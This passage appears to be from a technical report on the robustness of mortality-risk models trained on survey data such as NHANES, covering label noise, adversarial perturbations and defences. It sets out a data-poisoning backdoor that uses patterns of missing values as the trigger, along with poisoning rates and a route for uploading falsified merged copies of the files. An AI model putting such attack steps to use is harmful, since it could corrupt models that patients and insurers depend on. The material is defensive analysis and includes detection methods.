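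When all six vital signs became critically high, the logistic regression wrongly predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. Most of its inputs had negative coefficients, so a higher reading usually lowered the predicted risk. On the coma scale, however, it was the most consistent of the three models.

The researchers also tested XGBoost and AdaBoost, two boosting methods, which reacted little to changes in the vital signs, and a random forest, which reacted to most of them. The XGBoost result is a reason to run the same kind of test on survey models, many of which use boosted trees.

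Pias and colleagues tried to improve the models by adding synthetic deaths to the training data and giving real deaths more weight, but the models still missed many critical states and sometimes did worse. A transformer was more responsive than the LSTM and identified both very low and very high systolic pressure as dangerous, but it missed very slow breathing and high fever. The researchers suggest applying medical rules first, so that obvious emergencies never depend on the model, or flagging patients who differ greatly from the training data, but they did not test either idea.

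The 66% is not an estimate of how often these models would miss a dying patient on a ward. Nearly all the cases are variations on five patients, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. Each case counts as a death because its readings are dangerous, although some real patients with such readings survive.

The same study's breast cancer tests show how much this assumption matters. The researchers took the records of patients who had survived five years and changed the tumour grade to 4, the most aggressive. The model gave an alert for only 6.7% of them, which the researchers considered a failure. But only 640 of the 3,002 real patients with grade 4 tumours, or 21%, had died, so the model may have been correct to give no alert for most of the altered records. This doubt doesn't apply when a model's predicted risk falls as six vital signs get worse.

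### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

A model can fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter or by ignoring one that does. The channel-wise LSTM did both in one case. It predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with the lowest possible movement score, 1 out of 6. When the score improved to 3 and the other responses stayed the same, the predicted risk rose to 58%.

A robustness test usually checks only for excessive sensitivity. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure falls from 110 to 90 mmHg, and his true risk of death rises from 8% to 25%. Because the wrong cuff can cause an error of 20 mmHg, the developer sets the perturbation budget at 20 mmHg and trains the model until its output stays constant within that range. The model now predicts 8% at both readings, so it passes the test but doesn't trigger the alarm, which is set at 22%. The test counts the second prediction as correct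 because it assigns the altered record the same outcome as the original. If the developer required a constant output within 20 mmHg of every reading, the prediction would also have to stay at 8% at 70 and 50 mmHg.

A looser requirement can hide the same decline. A common one, the Lipschitz condition, limits how fast the output may change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two records. If L is 0.2 percentage points per mmHg, the fall of 20 mmHg can add at most 4 points, so the prediction can't exceed 12%. Pias and colleagues warn that optimising a clinical model for this condition may make it even less responsive.

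A better test has two parts. The prediction should change by no more than a small amount τ when two records differ only by measurement error, and it should rise by at least d when a patient's condition becomes seriously worse:

- |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for measurement error
- f(x′) − f(x) ≥ d for a serious decline

Doctors have to decide which changes belong in each group, based on the starting value as well as the size of the change. A fall in systolic pressure from 130 to 120 mmHg is usually harmless, but a fall from 90 to 80 may be an emergency. They also have to consider changes in combination. If six vital signs each get worse by slightly less than their budgets, the cause is probably illness, since independent errors would rarely all be in the same direction.

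Some measurement errors are too large for any sensible perturbation budget. *Short-term blood pressure variability* lists causes of variation, from a heavy meal to a badly calibrated device, that can shift a single reading by 1 to 50 mmHg. A model whose predictions did not respond to changes of 50 mmHg would lose most of the information in blood pressure. Repeating the measurement with the right cuff is a better remedy than making the model that insensitive.

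### Random noise and the worst case

Researchers use "robustness" for many of these problems. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 publications into eight concepts of robustness. The examples in the table apply these concepts to mortality models trained on surveys.

| Concept | Example in a survey-trained model |
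|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | A cuff that is too small for the arm |
| Missing data | A skipped question about smoking |
| Label noise | A death that the record linkage missed |
| Imbalanced data | A sample in which few people died |
| Feature extraction and selection | A different choice of the 20 best inputs |
| Model specification and learning | Different settings for the boosted trees |
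| External data and domain shift | An NHANES model applied to British volunteers |
| Adversarial attacks | An applicant who denies smoking to get a cheaper policy |

The review counts 526 combinations of medical field, type of data, type of model and concept. Unintended input perturbations were the most common of the eight concepts, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%). Adversarial attacks accounted for about 40 combinations (8%), roughly 90% of which involved images. All were in work on deep learning, where attacks made up 15% of 269 combinations. No study in the review tested an attack on linear models, boosted trees or random forests, the usual models for survey data. The search ended in March 2023 and left out papers that only proposed a new attack, so the count of attacks is somewhat low.

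Patients, applicants and insurers have financial reasons to falsify questionnaires and diagnosis codes. Balendran and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks don't occur in real clinical settings because developers and testers create them, which may be true of invisible noise in an X-ray but is less convincing for these data.

A developer might hope that a test with random noise would cover attacks as well. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, provide a clear example of such a test. They add random values from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the numerical inputs, measure the model's mean squared error (MSE) over the whole dataset, and repeat this many times. Their robustness score is the smallest θ for which

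P(MSE with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

A noise level of σ = 1 means that the noise in each input has the same standard deviation as the input. At that level, a network that predicts heart disease had a score θ of about 0.205, which is 1.94 times its error of 0.106 without noise. This score is close to the 0.25 that would result from giving every patient a 50% risk.

A model could score very well on this test and still be vulnerable to attack, because the score is an average over all patients and can stay good even when a few predictions change completely. Levene and Harris also leave categorical inputs unchanged, so in a survey their test would omit the answers about smoking and diagnoses.

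The main difficulty is that random changes rarely produce the worst combination. If each of 20 inputs moves up or down by a fixed amount at random, all 20 move in the most harmful direction about once in a million draws (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A test with 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss that combination, while an attacker who knows a linear model's coefficients can find it immediately. Random changes also did far less damage than a deliberate search in Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues' experiments with hospital records.

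A model that withstands worst-case changes to its inputs also withstands random noise, but only if the noise stays within the same perturbation budget. For example, a model that withstands every change of up to 2 kg in a person's weight may still fail when a clerk enters the weight in pounds.

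## Errors and manipulation in the training data

An error in the training data can change the predictions for everyone the model later scores, whereas a false answer on an application form changes only one person's predicted risk. An ordinary test may not reveal the error, because developers usually take test records from the same file, which has the same errors.

To poison a model, an attacker has to alter the data somewhere between the survey interview and the finished model.

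| Stage | Who could alter the data | Main obstacle to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and examination | Participants, interviewers, laboratory staff | A participant fills only one row and can't choose its outcome |
| Matching to death records | Government statisticians | Few people have access |
| Publication | CDC staff, or an intruder in CDC's systems | Other people hold earlier copies |
| Copies shared online | Anyone who uploads one | Very little |
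| Preparation for training | The developer's staff, contractors or cloud provider | Only the developer's own checks |

Participants are the least likely attackers. *Comparative Analysis of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey* (Mirel, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an annual sample of about 5,000 people from 15 counties. The survey selects them at random, so conspirators couldn't arrange to take part.

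The developer's staff have the most freedom to change the training data, and they can damage it by accident. NHANES records a refusal to answer as a number such as 7, 77 or 777, depending on the question. If a developer forgets to recode it, the model may treat a refusal as 777 drinks a day. Deleting incomplete records shrinks the sample. Mirel and colleagues lost 5% to 11% of each sample by excluding people with missing, refused or "don't know" answers to a few demographic questions.

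### Deliberate changes to the public death files

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) puts some false values into its public mortality files to protect participants' privacy. With exact dates and causes of death, someone could identify a participant from other public records and then look up that person's survey answers and blood tests. NCHS released a file protected this way for NHANES III in 2007, and its *Public-Use Linked Mortality Files* for 1999–2018 have the same protection.

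Mirel and colleagues describe the procedure for the files with follow-up to 2015:

1. Statisticians compared the records of participants who had died with other public data, using social and demographic characteristics.
2. If a record correctly matched a unique record in those data, they treated it as at risk of identification.
3. For each record at risk, they chose at random whether to replace the date of death or the underlying cause with a synthetic value.

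Synthetic survival times leave the fact of death unchanged, but they can still make a five-year label wrong. If a woman died 58 months after her interview and the synthetic figure is 63 months, she will be labelled a survivor in the training data for a model that predicts death within five years.

Mirel and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting the same Cox models to the public files and to the restricted files, which contain the true values. The models used age, sex, ethnic group, education and marital status. For death from any cause, every hazard ratio (the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the death rate) differed by less than 5% between the two sets of files, and most by less than 1%.

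The differences were larger for particular causes of death. Among participants from 2007–2014, men's death rate from heart disease was 2.64 times women's in the public file and 2.22 times in the restricted one. That sample had only 1,573 deaths from all causes, so a few synthetic values could shift the result. The public-file estimate still fell within the restricted file's 95% confidence interval. The comparison is reassuring for simple models of overall mortality, but it did not include a flexible model with 150 inputs, which might fit the synthetic values more closely.

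When statisticians change the outcomes in records that someone could identify, they introduce label noise, meaning errors in the outcomes that a model learns. The changes are not an attack, because the statisticians choose records by the risk of identification, regardless of the effect on a prediction. The statisticians also document the procedure, and they don't tie the false values to a pattern that someone could later use to control the model.

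The noise may still affect some people more than others, since people with unusual characteristics are easier to identify. Mirel and colleagues advise caution with small ethnic groups, very old people and young adults, especially in the more recent surveys.

### Deaths that the matching missed

Other label errors come from the matching itself, which misses about 1.5% of deaths and wrongly links a few living people to a death record. If r is a group's true risk of death, m the share of deaths missed and f the share of living people wrongly coded as dead, a well-fitted model learns a risk of

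r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

At the overall error rates, f is about 0.02% for NHANES, and a true risk of 10% becomes 9.9%. An error this small would hardly matter to an insurer or a doctor.

Matching can miss a much larger share of deaths in one group than it does overall. Mirel and colleagues report that a participant was eligible for matching with only a first name, last name, and month and year of birth. Someone with so few identifiers is probably harder to match, particularly a woman who later changed her surname. If the procedure missed 10% of the deaths in some group, the model would learn a risk of 18% where the true risk was 20%. The test records would contain the same error, so the model would appear well calibrated.

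### A backdoor made of missing values

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, built one for models that predict death in hospital, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each record has 17 measurements for each of a patient's first 48 hours, and on average 57% of these 816 cells are blank. As in the models of Pias and colleagues, the developer fills the blanks and adds a marker showing which values are real.

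The trigger is a particular pattern of blanks, and the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a neural network on the patterns in real records and uses it to generate a new pattern that looks ordinary.
2. He takes a small share of the training records, deletes or fills in values until each has this pattern, and reverses the outcome label.
3. The developer trains a model on the data, and the model learns to associate the pattern with the false outcome.
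4. The attacker imposes the same pattern on a new patient's record and gets the prediction he wants.

Joe and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on four models. With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest, a linear model. An earlier backdoor by some of the same researchers, which altered the measurements themselves, required poisoning 3% of the records to reach the same success rate.

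Joe and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Random guessing scored 0.115 on their data. With 2% of the training records poisoned, the models' scores on records with the trigger fell by up to 0.45, to below the score for random guessing. On unaltered records, the average drop was only about 0.01, so a developer who ran the usual tests would probably not notice the poisoning. Poisoning 5% of the records to hide deaths did reduce performance on unaltered records, because only 13.5% of the training records were deaths and the poisoning left too few genuine ones for the models to learn from.

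The attack could also target a specific group. When the researchers poisoned only the records of patients over 80 kg, the trigger also affected lighter patients. They made the attack more selective by adding the trigger to some lighter patients' records while keeping the true labels.

This is an early result from one hospital database, and the models tested did not include boosted trees. The attack also depends on the model learning from the markers for missing values. The generated patterns of missing values resembled real ones, and Joe and colleagues conclude that a person inspecting the data would be very unlikely to notice the trigger. However, a program that counted duplicates would probably expose the attack, because each run used a single pattern for all the poisoned records, and two real patients would rarely have exactly the same blanks among 816 cells.

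### Official files and unofficial copies

Looking for altered records by counting identical patterns of missing values would be less effective in a survey, because many unaltered records also share a pattern. Non-smokers, for example, aren't asked how many cigarettes they smoke, and people who miss the examination have no laboratory values. At the lowest poisoning rate that Joe and colleagues report, an attacker would have to alter only about 190 of the records used for IMPACT, and those records might not stand out.

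The trigger could also be easier to use on an insurance application, because an applicant can leave questions blank, while a hospital patient can't control which measurements appear in his record. Twelve optional questions allow 4,096 patterns of blanks and answers, and the attacker could pick one that few people produce by chance. The trigger would work only if the model treated a blank as information, which boosted-tree programs often do automatically by learning which branch a missing value should follow. It wouldn't work if the developer rejected incomplete forms.

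Altering the official NHANES files would be much harder. The attacker would have to break into CDC's systems or recruit someone inside, and researchers who had downloaded the files earlier could discover the change by comparing copies.

An attacker could merge the survey and death files into one table, falsify 190 rows and upload the result as an unofficial copy. Such tables save developers a lot of work because NHANES comes in many separate files. Most are presumably harmless. Data Description's *NHANES 2021-2023*, for example, is a teaching file with 6,337 cases from a cycle that the public death files don't cover. But a developer can't tell from a merged table alone what its creator removed or changed.

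Even a reputable archive may not check its contents. DataLumos, which archives federal data at risk of removal, has a copy of CDC's NHANES files dated April 2026. It also has a copy of some National Center for Health Statistics estimates from NHANES, which the archive's operator warns it distributes exactly as received and has not reviewed.

### Groups that the data represent poorly

Models can also work worse for one group when nobody has tampered with the data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for such differences in the NHANES data that Qiu and colleagues had used for IMPACT. Their method, AEquity, trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct each group's records. It then tracks how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and produces a score, AEq, on a log₂ scale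 of sample size. A higher score means the group's records are harder to learn, so the model needs more or better data from that group.

Gulamali and colleagues use the scores to look for three problems:

- Label bias means that the chosen outcome represents the groups differently. The sign is a gap between their scores.
- Sampling bias means that the data include too few people from one group. Combining the groups leaves the score no higher than that of the better-represented group, and a balanced sample should fix the problem.
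- Complexity bias means that one group is more varied. Combining the groups raises the score, and the developer should collect more data from the harder group.

The gap between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so the researchers chose the five-year outcome. They diagnosed complexity bias and prioritized data from Black participants. Training a boosted-tree model this way reduced the difference in AUROC between the two groups by up to 80%, or 0.08, which implies a fall from about 0.10 to 0.02. AEquity also did better than a balanced sample or recalibration.

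Part of this improvement may come from the longer prediction period, since the original model predicted death within one year and the improved one predicted death within five. An insurer that needs a one-year prediction can't switch to a five-year one.

The published scores also don't fit the diagnosis. Gulamali and colleagues say that the combined score for five-year death was higher than either group's, but they print 7.00 for the combined data, 7.00 for White participants and 6.6 for Black participants. The last two differ by 0.4, not 0.60. The method's rule gives priority to the group with the higher score, which would be White participants. There may be a misprint, but the published scores don't support the decision to favour data from Black participants. The difference in AUROC is better evidence that the original model worked less well for one group.

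Changes in recruitment could affect such gaps in future models. The CDC oversampled no racial or ethnic group from August 2021 to August 2023, though it planned to resume oversampling for 2025–2026 (CDC, 2025).

### Undocumented changes to federal datasets

*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) compared health datasets from several US agencies with archived versions. According to figures quoted in a forum post, *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), 114 of the 232 datasets had been substantially altered, and only 15 of those 114 indicated that a change had occurred. In 106 of them, the word "gender" had been changed to "sex".

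*Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource) describes a study covering 20 January to 25 March 2025. The edits followed a 20 January executive order directing agencies to remove what it called gender ideology. KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* (2025) reviewed the state of federal health data that August. The table lists the affected datasets and fields described in these sources.

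| Dataset | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' use of health care, 2021 | "Gender" became "sex" in a column heading, the title and the description | The Journalist's Resource |
| CDC data on adult tobacco use worldwide | "Gender" became "sex" | Freilich and Kesselheim |
| CDC data on stroke deaths, 2015–2017 | "Gender" became "sex" | Freilich and Kesselheim |
| CDC survey data on nutrition, physical activity and obesity | "Gender" became "sex" | Freilich and Kesselheim |
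| CDC data on heart disease deaths | "Gender" became "sex" | KFF |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey | "Gender" became "sex"; recent data lack questions on sex at birth and transgender identity | KFF |
| Four datasets, not named | "Social determinants of health" became "non medical factors" | The Journalist's Resource |

None of these entries names NHANES. The dataset on nutrition, physical activity and obesity sounds similar, but it may come from the telephone survey, since CDC publishes a dataset from that survey under almost the same title. It is unconfirmed whether any NHANES file was among the 114.

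The known changes to NHANES itself affect new data, not the answers in the 1999–2018 files that developers use to train mortality models. *Summary of Questionnaire Changes* (2025), filed in February, added "another gender" as an option when interviewers list the members of a household. In April, CDC submitted another change to the survey's documents to comply with executive orders, according to the Data Rescue Project, a volunteer archive. The record doesn't identify the affected questions.

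Renaming the column for sex would not change a mortality model's predictions, as long as the codes for male and female stay the same and the developer's program doesn't look up the column by its old name. Freilich and Kesselheim compared only words, so their study can't show whether anyone altered numbers. But it shows that an official file can change without a note in its log.

Removing a question has a more lasting effect, because nobody can recover answers that interviewers never collected. Bouton and Redfield (2026), in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, counted about 360 collections that had dropped at least one question on these topics within a year. One was the National Health Interview Survey, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection Related to Sexual Orientation*. Davy and colleagues trained their mortality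 models on earlier rounds of that survey. Future developers won't be able to check whether such a model works equally well for transgender people.

### Checks before training

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. If two copies of a file have the same checksum under a standard method such as SHA-256, they are almost certainly identical. A developer can therefore compare the checksum of a fresh download from CDC with that of an older copy in an independent archive. The archive may have gaps, though. The Data Rescue Project, for example, describes its NHANES copy as incomplete because some files were too large. A checksum posted beside a doubtful file provides little assurance, because whoever altered the file could have replaced the checksum too.

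The developer can check a merged table, which has no official version, by rebuilding it from CDC's separate files and comparing every cell, using each participant's sequence number to match the rows. This would find every false label and added blank, and the developer could then use the rebuilt table instead.

Comparing the data with published totals is a quicker but weaker check. Mirel and colleagues counted 4,107 deaths among 16,342 adults in their 1999–2006 sample. If an attacker had changed 65 of those adults (0.4%) from dead to alive, a developer who applied the same exclusions to the 2015 file would count 65 fewer deaths than the published total. If the attacker had also changed 65 others from alive to dead, the total would still match. Comparing deaths by age group and sex would make this harder to hide.

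The developer should also record where each file came from, when they downloaded it, its checksum and which death linkage it uses. Official files contain mistakes, which agencies correct later. For example, the Health and Retirement Study, another US survey, issued a notice titled *Correction to Outlier Value at F107*, asking users to change one person's answer from 11,000,000 to 11,000. Anyone with an older download will keep the wrong number unless they see the notice or check for implausible values.

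None of these checks would reveal the agency's synthetic values or the deaths that the matching missed, because those errors are in the official files. A developer can apply to test the finished model on the restricted files, which have no synthetic values, according to CDC's *2019 Restricted-Use Linked Mortality Files* page. The restricted files come from the same matching, though, so they lack the same deaths.

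A developer can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. A model can learn a trigger only if the pattern occurs in its training data, so the developer needs to test only the patterns of blanks found there. The developer can impose each one on the records of people who died and check whether their predicted risk falls sharply. Some fall is normal, because deleting answers removes information. A pattern that makes nearly everyone look healthy, including people whose remaining answers indicate serious illness, would justify a closer look at the training records that share it.

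## Defences and what they cost

An applicant can still lie to a model that was trained on clean data. A developer can train the model to react less to small changes in its inputs, screen out suspicious records, or leave out questions that people can easily answer falsely. Each defence reduces accuracy somewhat or burdens some honest people. No one seems to have tested these defences on a mortality model trained on a national survey, so the evidence comes from clinical studies, hospital records and other tabular data.

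### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the model's average loss on the records as they stand. Min–max training minimises the loss on the most damaging version of each record within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [max over x′ of L(θ; x′, y)], with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ

Here y is the true outcome. Suppose a logistic model has two inputs, systolic blood pressure and glucose, both in standard deviations above the average, and its score is −2 + 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. One man in the training data has values of 1.0 and 0.5, and he died. With a budget of 0.2 for each input, a training step on his record goes as follows:

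1. The model gives him a score of −1.0, a risk of 26.9%.
2. Because he died, the loss grows as his predicted risk falls. The attack therefore lowers both inputs by 0.2, and his risk drops to 22.4%.
3. The training program updates the coefficients using the altered record. The slope of the loss is (0.224 − 1) times each altered input, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the coefficients rise from 0.8 to 0.862 and from 0.4 to 0.423.

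On the original record, the same step would have raised the coefficients to 0.873 and 0.437. If the man had survived, the attack would have raised both inputs, and the update would have lowered the coefficients more than ordinary training does. Over many records, the coefficients usually end up smaller, much as they would if the developer had penalised |b₁|ε₁ + |b₂|ε₂, the most that the attack can shift a linear score.

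Smaller coefficients reduce how much a false value can change the prediction, but they also shrink the predicted difference between people whose health really differs. If all the coefficients were zero, no false value could change the prediction, and everyone would get the same predicted risk.

In a neural network, the attack in step 2 may miss the worst case, and training then protects only against the changes the attack found. Djilani and colleagues' context defence had this weakness when they built it with gradient attacks alone.

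### Bounds that no attack can exceed

A program can calculate limits on the predicted risk that hold for every record within the budget, without searching for a damaging one. Interval bound propagation calculates these limits by passing ranges of values through each layer of the network.

The table shows how a small network with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, processes the same man's data. The network outputs the logarithm of his yearly death rate, which stays constant over time.

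| Quantity | At his values | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, x₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Glucose, x₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Score = 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 6 | −4.25 | −4.85 | −3.65 |
| Ten-year risk of death | 13.3% | 7.5% | 22.9% |

If an insurer offers a cheaper policy below a risk of 7%, the table proves that no change within the budget can get this man that policy. It can't prove the same for a cutoff of 8%, even though the lowest risk he can actually reach is 9.1%. The limits are too wide because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ use the same glucose value. Unit h₁ is lowest when glucose is high and h₂ is lowest when glucose is low, so they can't both be at their lowest at once.

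Potter, Maxenti and Everett (2023), in *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization*, trained survival models with bounds of this kind. Their method, SAWAR, combines interval bound propagation with CROWN, which writes each unit's limits as linear functions of the original inputs and so keeps track of shared values. In the example above, CROWN would find the exact range. SAWAR minimises

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (upper bound on the worst-case loss)

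with κ set to 0.5. At κ = 0, the network can lower its loss by ignoring the inputs and giving everyone nearly the same survival curve.

Potter and colleagues compared SAWAR with five other ways to train a neural survival model on ten public medical datasets, which range in size from 146 patients with prostate cancer to 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 and over. Three of the five methods train on records altered by random noise, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD). The other two are DRAFT, which has no protection against altered inputs, and AAE-Cox, which first compresses the inputs with a second network.

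The table gives SAWAR's average rank among the six methods, where 1 is best, with the best rival in brackets. The integrated Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted survival and actual outcomes, so it reflects calibration as well as ranking. The likelihood measures the probability the model assigned to the observed outcomes. Budgets are in standard deviations and apply to every input.

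| Test | Budget | C-index | Brier score | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0 | 2.3 (AAE-Cox, 2.5) | 2.2 (AAE-Cox, 2.5) | 1.7 (AAE-Cox, 1.8) |
| FGSM attack | 0.2 | 1.5 (AAE-Cox, 2.3) | 1.3 (AAE-Cox, 2.1) | 1.3 (AAE-Cox, 2.1) |
| FGSM attack | 0.5 | 1.6 (AAE-Cox, 2.8) | 1.3 (AAE-Cox, 2.5) | 1.3 (AAE-Cox, 2.3) |
| FGSM attack | 1.0 | 3.2 (PGD, 2.7) | 1.9 (PGD, 2.3) | 1.4 (AAE-Cox, 2.5) |
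| Worst-case bound | 0.5 | 1.2 (DRAFT, 3.0) | 1.0 (PGD, 2.7) | 1.0 (PGD, 2.7) |

Calibration benefited most from SAWAR. On data from 4,699 participants in the Framingham heart study, the worst-case test with a budget of 0.5 raised DRAFT's Brier score from about 0.11 to 0.618, but raised SAWAR's only to 0.122. DRAFT's C-index fell only from 0.722 to 0.688, because the test pushed nearly everyone's predicted risk far too high but roughly preserved the order of those risks.

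On unaltered data, SAWAR's C-index was on average 1.6% higher than DRAFT's, but it was slightly lower in some of the small datasets. Among 394 patients with diabetic eye disease, it was 0.647, compared with 0.669 for DRAFT.

The worst-case results overstate SAWAR's advantage, because the test uses the same kind of bound that SAWAR minimises in training. When the bound is loose for another model, that model looks more fragile than it is. On the Olmsted County data, at a budget of 0.5, DRAFT's C-index fell from 0.921 to 0.158 while SAWAR's fell only from 0.927 to 0.925, and part of that gap may come from the bound. A C-index above 0.9 is also unusually high for a mortality model, so one of the inputs may reveal the outcome. The FGSM results are fairer evidence, and SAWAR led on all three measures up to a budget of 0.8. But FGSM takes a single step, and a stronger attack might have found more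 damaging perturbations.

The budget covers ordinary variation in blood pressure or glucose, but it is also too small to cover a false answer about smoking. SAWAR trained with budgets of up to 0.5 standard deviations. If 20% of people smoke, the yes-or-no column for smoking has a standard deviation of 0.4, so changing a "yes" to a "no" moves it by 2.5 standard deviations.

*Adversarial Robust Federated Learning for Secure Mortality Risk Prediction* (2026) applies min–max training to federated models that predict deaths in intensive care. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the updated parameters. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than other methods on two public datasets, but the hospitals were simulated. Its list of materials names only one attack script and gives the placeholder "commit-hash" instead of a version, so readers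 can't tell which code produced the attacks. Training each hospital's model on altered inputs also doesn't stop a dishonest hospital from sending poisoned parameters, and combining the updates privately could make such a hospital harder to identify.

### Screening records before the model scores them

An anomaly detector leaves the mortality model alone and flags records that look unlike the normal ones. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, argue that training a detector on every patient makes it too tolerant, because some patients' genuine readings are so irregular that altered ones don't stand out. Their method has four steps:

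1. It attacks each patient's records and scores the impact at each moment as |β| × (x′ − x)², where β is the input's coefficient in a simple regression on the outcome.
2. It sorts patients into two groups by how their scores develop over time, and labels the group with the lower scores "less vulnerable".
3. It trains the detector on that group's normal records.
4. It adds attacked versions of the same patients' records to the training data, so that the detector doesn't learn too narrow an idea of what is normal.

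Elnawawy and colleagues tested this on data covering glucose readings from 12 people with diabetes, hospital mortality, and sepsis in intensive care. In the mortality data, only 889 of 13,000 patients counted as less vulnerable. The average relative increase in recall (the share of altered records flagged) over detectors trained on everyone's normal records was 16.2% under an attack without access to the model and 3.93% under FGSM. The largest increase, 89.8%, came from a one-class support vector machine on the mortality data.

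Precision, the share of flagged records that had been altered, held up for every detector except one that compares each record with its nearest neighbours. Under FGSM, that detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten of its alarms were false.

The attacks in the mortality test should have been easy to detect, because the attacker could set a patient's pacemaker to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest rate in the data was 130. A rule that flagged every value above 130 would have caught these changes without any training. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that were might reduce its recall. Even without such evasion, recall under PGD was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of detectors trained on attacked records from all patients.

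A survey gives one row per person, so a developer would have to replace the scores over time with a single score. False answers are a harder problem because they often look normal, so a detector can't flag a smoker who denies smoking without also flagging many non-smokers.

### Defences for small tables

Survey models have few inputs, and the developer knows what each one means. This allows simpler defences than a large network needs.

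A monotone constraint lets the predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. XGBoost and LightGBM both offer this. A developer can require that smoking more cigarettes a day never lowers the predicted risk, and the program rejects any tree split that would break the rule. This stops attacks that exploit chance patterns, such as a dip in predicted risk at 30 cigarettes a day because few people in that range happened to die.

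A monotonicity constraint does not stop a man from lowering his predicted risk by saying he smokes five cigarettes a day instead of 20. But it makes the worst case easy to compute. If every input he can change has this constraint and a separate limit on how far he can change it, his lowest possible predicted risk is at the favourable end of every range. One prediction therefore gives the exact worst case, without a search through combinations of thresholds.

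Requiring predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increases should reduce accuracy only slightly where the true relationship also runs in one direction. The loss can be large for body mass index (BMI), because both very thin and very heavy people are at higher risk. The developer can leave BMI unconstrained or split it into two inputs, such as the number of points below 22 and the number above 27, and require predicted risk to rise with each.

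Ordinary tree training picks the threshold that best separates people who died from those who survived. Robust tree training also takes into account how many people are close enough to the threshold for an attack to move them across it. Suppose a split at a glucose of 5.5 mmol/L classifies 70 of 100 people correctly, but a change of 0.3 mmol/L could move 20 of those 70 to the wrong side. A split at 6.3 mmol/L classifies 66 correctly, and the same change could move only six of them. Ordinary training picks 5.5 and robust training picks 6.3, which classifies four fewer people correctly on unaltered data but ten more under attack.

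Robust training protects against small changes in measurements, but not against larger ones. It also handles lies about smoking poorly, because a yes-or-no question has no intermediate values where the developer could put a safer threshold. If the attack budget allows every smoker to say no, the question carries no information in the worst case and robust training stops using it, which is too pessimistic when most smokers tell the truth.

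**Dropping inputs that are easy to falsify.** If the model doesn't use the question about smoking, nobody gains by lying about it. Applicants can still lie about related questions, such as whether they have a chronic cough. The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loss in predictive performance can be small. Among women, relying on laboratory tests instead of all inputs lowered their model's AUROC by 0.015.

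The AUROC understates how much removing the smoking question affects individuals. If 20% of a group smoke, and the risk is 10% for smokers and 4.8% for non-smokers, a well-fitted model without the question gives everyone a risk of about 5.8%. This overstates the risk for non-smokers and gives every smoker most of the reduction they could have got by lying. Replacing the question with a cotinine test avoids this.

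Cross-checking answers catches careless lies without reducing the model's accuracy. For example, it catches a man who denies having diabetes but lists a diabetes drug among his medicines. It misses a man who leaves out both the disease and the drug, and it can't test an opinion such as self-rated health.

Checks for false answers also flag honest people who make mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants hide their diabetes, and a check catches 60% of them but also flags 2% of the other applicants. It flags 24 people who hid their diabetes and about 19 who didn't, and the insurer has to follow up on all 43. Medical tests are a stronger check than a second question, and the section on life insurance covers how insurers use them.

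### Explanations as a safeguard

Explanations could also help, because a doctor or auditor who sees which inputs raised a person's risk might notice a mistake. The most common kind for mortality models is the SHAP value, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The value for input i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction averages over every order in which the inputs could become known.

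Suppose a model uses only age and smoking, and its average prediction is a 5% risk. For a particular smoker, the average prediction is 8% if only his age is known, 7% if only his smoking is known, and 14% if both are known. Age adds 3 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 5. Smoking adds 2 or 6 points, so its value is 4. The two values add up to 9, the difference between his 14% prediction and the 5% average.

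Researchers often demonstrate this method on mortality models trained on NHANES, as Qiu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did. Its weakness is that the values depend on the comparison group, as they did for Chen and colleagues' 74-year-old man, so someone who wants a particular explanation can choose the group that gives it. If everyone in the group smoked, the SHAP value of smoking in the example above would be zero.

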